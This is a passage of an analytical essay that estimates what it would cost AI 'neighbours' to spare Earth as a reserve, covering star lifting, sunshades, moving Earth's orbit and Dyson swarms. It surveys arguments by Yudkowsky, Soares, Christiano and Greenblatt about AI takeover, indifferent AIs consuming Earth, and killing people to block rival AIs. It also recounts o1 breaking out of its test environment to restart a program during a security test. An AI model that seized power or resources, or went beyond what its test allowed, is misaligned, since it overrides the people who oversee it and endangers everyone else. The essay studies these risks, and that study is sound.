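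That result is less useful to a reserve than it sounds. With 87% of its mass left, the Sun would let Earth drift out to 1/0.87 = 1.15 AU. In Harry's model it would then shine 0.88 times as brightly as today, so Earth would receive

0.88 / 1.15² ≈ 0.67

of its present sunlight. A planet in the outer part of the habitable zone can have liquid water if it has enough carbon dioxide, but today's Earth would freeze solid. It would be in trouble much sooner, since at this rate sunlight would fall by 6 to 9% within the first billion years. The cause is that Harry combined the higher rate, which suits material kept inside Earth's orbit, with an orbit that widens. At the lower rate, sunlight would stay almost constant.

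Unlike flybys, removing mass from the Sun widens all the planets' orbits in the same proportion, so the ratios between their years don't change and Earth crosses no resonances. Scoggins and Kipping point out that star lifting can also keep sunlight constant on several inhabited planets at once, which Earth's neighbours might value.

Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes at least GM/R☉, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ J. At 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, this comes to 0.08% of the Sun's output. Scoggins and Kipping also cite a 2017 estimate by Matloff that is 100 times higher. They convert it to 1% of the Sun's output, the figure that Harry uses, but the correct conversion is 8%. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) suggests that star lifting would take more energy than the Sun's light could supply within Earth's distance. That would be true if the mass were removed quickly, but at these slow rates even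 the higher estimate leaves 92% of the Sun's output unused.

Any of this power that did not lift gas would heat the Sun's surface and warm Earth, just as light returned to the Sun by a swarm would. The operators would therefore have to heat areas of the Sun that did not face Earth.

The gas could do more damage. It would amount to about 1,700 times the present solar wind, the flow of particles the Sun gives off naturally. If it left in all directions at the speed of today's wind, it would compress the sunward side of Earth's magnetic shield from about ten Earth radii to three. Many satellites would lose their protection, and the atmosphere might erode faster. A reserve would therefore need the polar jets. Storing the gas inside Earth's orbit would also be a problem, because 0.13 solar masses gathered in one ball would ignite as a small star.

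### Neighbours who mine the Sun

Neighbours might remove material from the Sun for their own use. *On Eating the Sun* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into computers, machines and fuel within 10,000 years. It argues that a computer's maximum speed and memory depend on the energy in its mass, and that the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years. According to the essay, rival AIs would take this mass to gain an advantage. A single AI in control might be more cautious about decisions that are hard to undo, but would probably still take the mass, since it could later rebuild the machines into something else.

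Removing half of the Sun's mass in 10,000 years would mean removing 10²⁶ kg a year, two million times Harry's rate. If the material left the inner solar system, the Sun would be 3% lighter after 600 years. Earth would be 3% farther away and would receive 6% less sunlight, enough of a drop to freeze the whole planet in some climate models. The Sun's output would also fall, though perhaps only over millions of years, because the Sun stores so much heat. Once the Sun had settled at half its present mass, Earth would be at 2 AU and would receive less than 2% of today's sunlight.

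The tolerable rate is far lower. Neighbours could take 3 to 4 × 10¹⁹ kg a year indefinitely, since the Sun's brightening would make up for it. They could also take an extra 7 × 10²⁶ kg or so once, about a hundred Earth masses, before sunlight eventually fell by 0.2%. At the essay's pace they would reach that limit in about seven years. One reader suggested in the essay's discussion that neighbours could take 0.1% of the Sun without affecting anything on Earth. This is a little too optimistic. Removing that much, slightly more than the mass of Jupiter, would eventually reduce Earth's sunlight by 0.4 to 0.6% and cool the planet by about 1 °C, though mirrors could easily make up the difference.

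Heat would probably destroy the reserve before the cold did. Removing 10²⁶ kg a year takes at least 1,500 times the Sun's present output. Readers of the essay objected that it barely argues for its figure of 10,000 years, and one noted that pulling the Sun apart would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 20 million years. Fusion could supply the power faster, because turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases enough energy to lift 3,300 kg off the Sun. But if the machines wasted as much energy as they used for lifting, Earth would receive the heat of 1,500 suns and reach about 1,700 K, hot enough to melt rock. Limiting the warming to 0.3 °C would require keeping all but about a millionth of the total power away from Earth.

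Earth could probably survive its neighbours taking the Sun apart if they worked over tens of millions of years, lit Earth artificially, and directed their heat and gas away from it. The lighting would take less than a billionth of the Sun's present output. On the essay's schedule, Earth would need the kind of complete shade that Harry designed for the red giant, and any gap in it would be fatal. Either way, the residents would depend entirely on artificial light.

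SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues on the same forum that even an AI devoted to human survival would dim the Sun to make its hydrogen last, which would freeze the biosphere. The forum's moderators marked the post as below their standard for new writers. The post is right that lighter stars use their fuel more slowly, but the formula it gives applies to stars at least twice as heavy as the Sun. Its conclusion does not follow, because an AI trying to save hydrogen could still use a tiny amount of it to light Earth.

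Another reader of *On Eating the Sun* proposed a compromise in which neighbours would take two-thirds of the Sun's mass and leave a red dwarf, a small, dim star that could burn for trillions of years. Mirrors would bring Earth enough light. Scoggins and Kipping agree that faster lifting could turn the Sun into a red dwarf, and suggest moving planets inward to compensate. A red dwarf would give Earth a far longer future than ordinary star lifting, but its light would be redder and less useful to plants.

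Returning material to the Sun would take much longer than removing it, because gas that falls into the Sun releases as much energy as it took to lift. Keeping the Sun from brightening by more than 0.16% would limit returns to about 10²⁰ kg a year, so undoing seven years of mining at the essay's pace would take about seven million years.

The table compares the two approaches, with Harry's beam shown separately because its costs and risks differ so much from those of flybys.

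| | Raising Earth's orbit by flybys | Raising Earth's orbit by particle beam | Star lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8.8 × 10³² J to reach 1.5 AU, mostly from Jupiter; neighbours supply 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³¹ J | About 4 × 10³³ J to reach 1.2 AU | At least 5 × 10⁴⁰ J to remove 0.13 solar masses |
| Duration | About 6 billion years, with a pass every 6,000 years | 100 million years, or longer to match the Sun's brightening | About 5 billion years of continuous work |
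| Worst failure | One collision sterilises Earth, at least down to bacteria | A misdirected beam burns a region 1,000 km wide | Lifting too fast freezes Earth; wasted heat or uncontrolled gas could also ruin it |
| Reversibility | Flybys behind Earth would move it back, with the same risks | A beam behind Earth would move it back | Neighbours could return the gas if they had kept it, but only over millions to billions of years |

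## What sparing and tending Earth costs its neighbours, and whether they would pay

Arguments about whether neighbours would spare Earth usually start from the sunlight they would have to leave for it, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's total. The neighbours would also have to leave Earth's rock and metal unused, keep their heat and freight away from the planet, and perhaps expand more slowly. Later, somebody would have to protect Earth from the brightening Sun.

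The table gives each cost as a share of some larger resource. The last column converts each share into dollars from a $170 billion fortune, the figure Yudkowsky uses in his argument about whether neighbours would pay. Most of these shares are rough calculations that don't appear in any published source.

| What the neighbours give up | Share | On a fortune of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 |
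| All the light through a gap at Mercury's distance, if nothing behind it catches the rest | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | $2.2 million |
| Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the solar system's mass | $510,000 |
| Earth's matter, if they cannot mine the Sun | 0.2% of the planets' mass | $380 million |
| Earth's matter, if they cannot mine the giant planets either | Half of the rocky planets' mass | $86 billion |
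| All near-Earth asteroids | Less than 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the planets' mass | Less than $130 |
| Keeping the heat of outer collectors away from Earth | Up to 0.8% of the work those collectors do | $1.4 billion |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the galaxies within reach | $34 |
| A sunshade for a billion years, replaced every 50 years | 6 × 10⁻⁹ of the planets' mass | $1,000 |
| Moving Earth outward for a billion years | 9 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output | $1.60 |
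| Star lifting | 0.08% to 8% of the Sun's output | $140 million to $14 billion |

Adding these shares together would make no sense, because they are fractions of different quantities. A sunshade, a wider orbit and star lifting are also alternatives, so the neighbours would provide only one at a time.

### Which cost could be the largest

Sparing Earth would deny its neighbours half of the rock and metal in the inner planets. That loss matters only to neighbours who need a great deal of solid material and cannot get it from Jupiter, whose usable 13% has about 40 times the mass of Earth. Building thin collectors would take only a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

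Earth's neighbours would give up more energy by keeping their heat away from Earth than by letting sunlight reach it. If collectors beyond Earth's orbit radiated heat only outward, they would do up to 0.8% less work, a loss 18 million times as large as Earth's share of sunlight. They could reduce this loss by blocking only the heat that would reach Earth. The reserve would also rule out some designs, such as a complete sphere just outside Earth's orbit.

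Delay matters most to neighbours who want to settle other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach over time. A signal sent today could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year a year, so the volume within it shrinks each year by a fraction of about 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) likewise puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year.

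Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would hardly delay anyone. The launches to other galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would use six hours of the Sun's output, and giving up Earth's share of the light would add ten microseconds to that time. Any real delay would come from limiting industry on Earth in the early years.

In a race between neighbours, even a short delay could be a serious disadvantage. If industry doubles every seven months, as it does late in the Mercury plan, a builder who starts a month late stays about 9% behind its rivals, and one who starts a year late has less than a third of their capacity. A loss of one part in five billion to the neighbours as a group could therefore decide which of them controls the solar system.

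Neighbours who want the Sun's own mass would give up the most by sparing Earth. As long as Earth relied on natural sunlight, they could remove only a tiny fraction of that mass without harming the planet. They would have to forgo nearly all the rest unless they worked slowly and lit Earth artificially.

### Why a small cost might still go unpaid

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay for MIRI accepts that sparing Earth's sunlight would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but argues that this alone does not make Earth safe. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has $170 billion, but he will not give a stranger $77.18, the same fraction of his fortune. He could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth gives him no reason to want any particular thing. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before buying three billion things, and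 there are far more possible things to buy.

Residents might offer to pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he will not pay that if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Trade would protect Earth only if the residents could produce more with their sunlight, by the neighbours' standards, than the neighbours could produce with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. People who expect trade to protect humans often cite the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they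 need 25 and 45. The example compares only these two options and leaves out a third, in which Freedonia takes Sylvania's land.

Some readers objected that he treats conquest as effortless when people would resist. Resistance would matter while machines still depended on Earth, but neighbours who controlled a Dyson swarm could take Earth's sunlight without landing.

The argument also assumes that at least one neighbour wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from AI systems that persist with hard problems. He cites o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. During a security test, the program o1 had to attack failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system running the test and started the program itself. An AI that was content with one solar panel would disappoint its makers, who would build another AI. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

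The essay disputes only the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky also believes that machines will not care about people, but he calls that a different and longer argument and does not try to make it here. He adds that if machines did care, the solar system would not need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to power everyone's body, and that is a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

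Within that scope, the argument succeeds. The solar system is so large that sparing Earth would take only a small share of its resources, but somebody still has to want to spare it. The title goes further than the argument by stating flatly that superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight.

### What an indifferent neighbour would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people or any other sentient life could use both the Sun and the biosphere. It would burn living things if that released more energy than collecting them took. Wrapping or dismantling the Sun would kill them anyway. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and killing people seems easier than watching them forever.

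The biosphere contains very little energy by comparison with the Sun's output. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² J, which the Sun gives off in 50 microseconds. Soares is right that a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo this energy, but almost any reason to keep the biosphere would outweigh the gain.

His point about rivals is stronger, because a competitor could threaten everything the AI had. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, replied in the comments that policing people would take few resources. Several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's body. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 48 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, or nearly 500 times what a body needs, so there would be plenty of power for guards.

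### Whether a little care would be enough

In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay its expansion by "more like a month than a year". At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. With so little at stake, he wrote, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate incidental effects". Human societies devote much more than a trillionth of their resources to preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods that most people doubt exist. He thought an AI could have "a lot of plausible ways to care a little bit" about the civilisation that created it.

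Shulman agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". Neither thought people would be safe. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mainly because rival AIs might need to move fast or seize resources during a war, and because weak AIs might kill people to win. He also thought rapid industry on Earth was a more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

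Soares replied that he was describing an AI with no concern for people at all, and that whether a real AI would care slightly was a separate question. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved copy instead of keeping the originals.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay questioned the comparison with Arnault. One estimated in the discussion of the MIRI essay that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or 0.06% of his fortune. That is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. An earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates instead and answered this point by saying that Gates gives to causes he chooses, not to whoever asks. Another reader wrote that people would only be asking for "the right to keep something we already have", like the founder of a small firm who loses it in a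 takeover and asks to keep receiving the $77 a year it used to earn.

A third reader noted that Arnault could not afford to give $77 to everyone, whereas a machine would need to spare only one Earth. A critic answered that humans are only one of countless things a machine might choose to preserve, and that its machine predecessors might each want an Earth. The readers' objections show that Arnault is a poor guide to how neighbours with some concern for people would behave, but they offer neighbours without that concern no reason to give up resources for Earth.

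Even neighbours who care about people might not pay enough to keep them alive. In the same discussion, one reader imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival in an economy that was rapidly taking Earth apart. Food, air and a protected place to live would cost more than that, so the person would die.

This difficulty is greater for a reserve than for its residents. If producing food with artificial light took a hundred times the energy that bodies use, eight billion people could live in shelters on 80 terawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Earth's sunlight is more than 2,000 times that. Neighbours willing to give up a trillionth of the Sun's output could therefore feed everyone in shelters but could not leave Earth its sunlight. Those willing to give up a billionth could do both, though they might not accept limits on their heat or forgo the use of Earth's matter.

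Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and which considers what would happen if AIs seized almost all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Sheltering people would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take a trillionth. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He thinks that motive would fail about a fifth of the time because the AIs were impatient, could not stop racing one another, or never got around to it.

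That leaves about a 70% chance that small motives would be enough to protect people from industrial expansion. After including other dangers, such as violence during the takeover, Greenblatt expects about half of people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. Earth must be less likely to survive as a reserve than people are to survive, because some survivors would be in shelters or computers.

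Others have drawn different conclusions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity would probably survive and live well without holding power, because AIs that valued human welfare even slightly could provide for it with few resources. In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin predicts either relatively few deaths or extinction. He expects people to fight back rather than simply die as industry spreads around them.

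A year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that a machine that valued every galaxy equally would spare Earth only if it valued Earth more than all three, however many billions of galaxies it had left. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large in absolute terms. He thinks most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The dispute therefore depends on whether machines would think in shares, as people often do, or in absolute amounts, and nobody has yet observed a mind with enough resources to test this.

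### Care that residents would not want

Neighbours who cared about people might still want to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that caring about people in the right way is "a narrow target". An AI might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people permanently to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as examples, not predictions. Their main view, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, is that an AI would most likely consume Earth for its resources.

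The supplement also argues against expecting machines to keep people for what people produce. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that an AI that liked art, truth or symmetry could find a better source than people.

Christiano disagreed with Soares about how narrow the target is, arguing that someone who wants to help other creatures will usually try something else if they see that the creatures hate the help. This is a reasonable answer for people who can object, but it works less well for the rest of a reserve, because wild animals cannot. According to the supplement, even people who love nature might remove its parasites. Kind neighbours might see a great deal of suffering in Earth's ecosystems and want to end it. Doing so could leave a pleasant planet without the wild ecosystems the reserve was meant to protect.

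### From restraint to service

For the first few hundred million years, Earth would mainly need its neighbours to leave it alone. Once they had a swarm, this would take some work, since they would have to keep the gap clear and the collectors on course. But they would not have to provide Earth with anything the Sun was not already providing.

As the Sun brightened, Earth would need active help, although people could probably manage without it for 250 to 500 million years.

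Some motives would lead neighbours to leave Earth alone but not to help it. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular. Such neighbours might let Earth overheat, because the Sun would be causing the harm and nobody would have crossed a boundary. Neighbours who wanted the residents to live well would help, and helping would take little extra energy. Moving Earth outward for a billion years takes about a fiftieth as much energy as the sunlight Earth needs in that time, not counting losses in the machinery.

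A lapse in restraint would also do more harm, and sooner, than a failed shade. If the neighbours closed the gap and sent the captured energy elsewhere, much of the ocean surface could freeze within a year or so. If a shade failed 250 million years from now, Earth would eventually warm by about 4 °C, and the residents would have years to replace it before most of that warming occurred. They would have less time as the Sun brightened.

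### Whether residents could do the work

The residents could probably maintain a sunshade themselves if they had access to the Moon and the space around L1. Even a billion years from now, lifting each year's replacement material off the Moon would take only about three gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Over the billion years, the shade would use about 0.02% of the Moon's mass even if nobody recycled the old material. Adding the Moon to the reserve would increase the matter the neighbours gave up by just over 1%.

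Moving Earth would be harder for the residents alone. It would take an average of about 3,500 terawatts, 170 times the power people use now. Flybys could draw most of this energy from Jupiter, but the residents would have to send huge bodies through their neighbours' territory for a billion years. Star lifting is even less suitable for a small, independent reserve because it would change the star everyone shares.

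No work by the residents could replace their neighbours' restraint, because they could not hold open a gap in someone else's swarm.

Their neighbours might also refuse to let them try. People who could build a shade thousands of kilometres wide could probably build computers too, and Soares expects an AI to fear that people might create a rival AI. In his exchange with Shulman, he mentioned an outcome in which humanity would be "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". He considered it unlikely, and Shulman thought neighbours would give up little by avoiding such limits. If the neighbours did keep technology at a low level, the residents could not protect themselves from the Sun, so the neighbours would have to do it for them. The reserve would be much safer if the neighbours allowed a space industry and sent inspectors to watch for rival AIs.

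### A promise for hundreds of millions of years

The Catholic Church, one of the oldest institutions still operating, is about 2,000 years old. A promise to protect Earth for 250 million years would have to last 125,000 times as long. If the chance of a fatal failure is p in each century, the chance of getting through N centuries without one is

(1 − p)ᴺ

For a 90% chance of lasting 2.5 million centuries, the chance of failure in each century, p, can be no more than about one in 24 million, a level of reliability that no human institution has come close to.

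Machines might do better. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could store a set of goals without error and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Digital copies can check one another for changes, and an institution with many copies could survive losing most of them. But neighbours would still have to choose to bind themselves to a promise before their values changed, and everyone else able to darken the Sun would have to join them or submit to them.

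The residents could not enforce the promise from Earth. They would be safer if several independent groups of neighbours had the power and a reason to stop any one of them from breaking it. But rivalry between those groups could also start the kind of race in which sparing Earth becomes a large sacrifice. Engineering could reduce what the promise had to cover, for example by putting collectors on orbits timed to miss Earth or by moving the planet outward instead of shading it.

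Whoever made the promise would also have to define whom it protected. Species rarely last that long, so the people who first needed a sunshade would probably not be human in today's sense. Either the neighbours would have to accept those descendants as the rightful residents, or the residents would have to prevent their own evolution for longer than mammals have existed.
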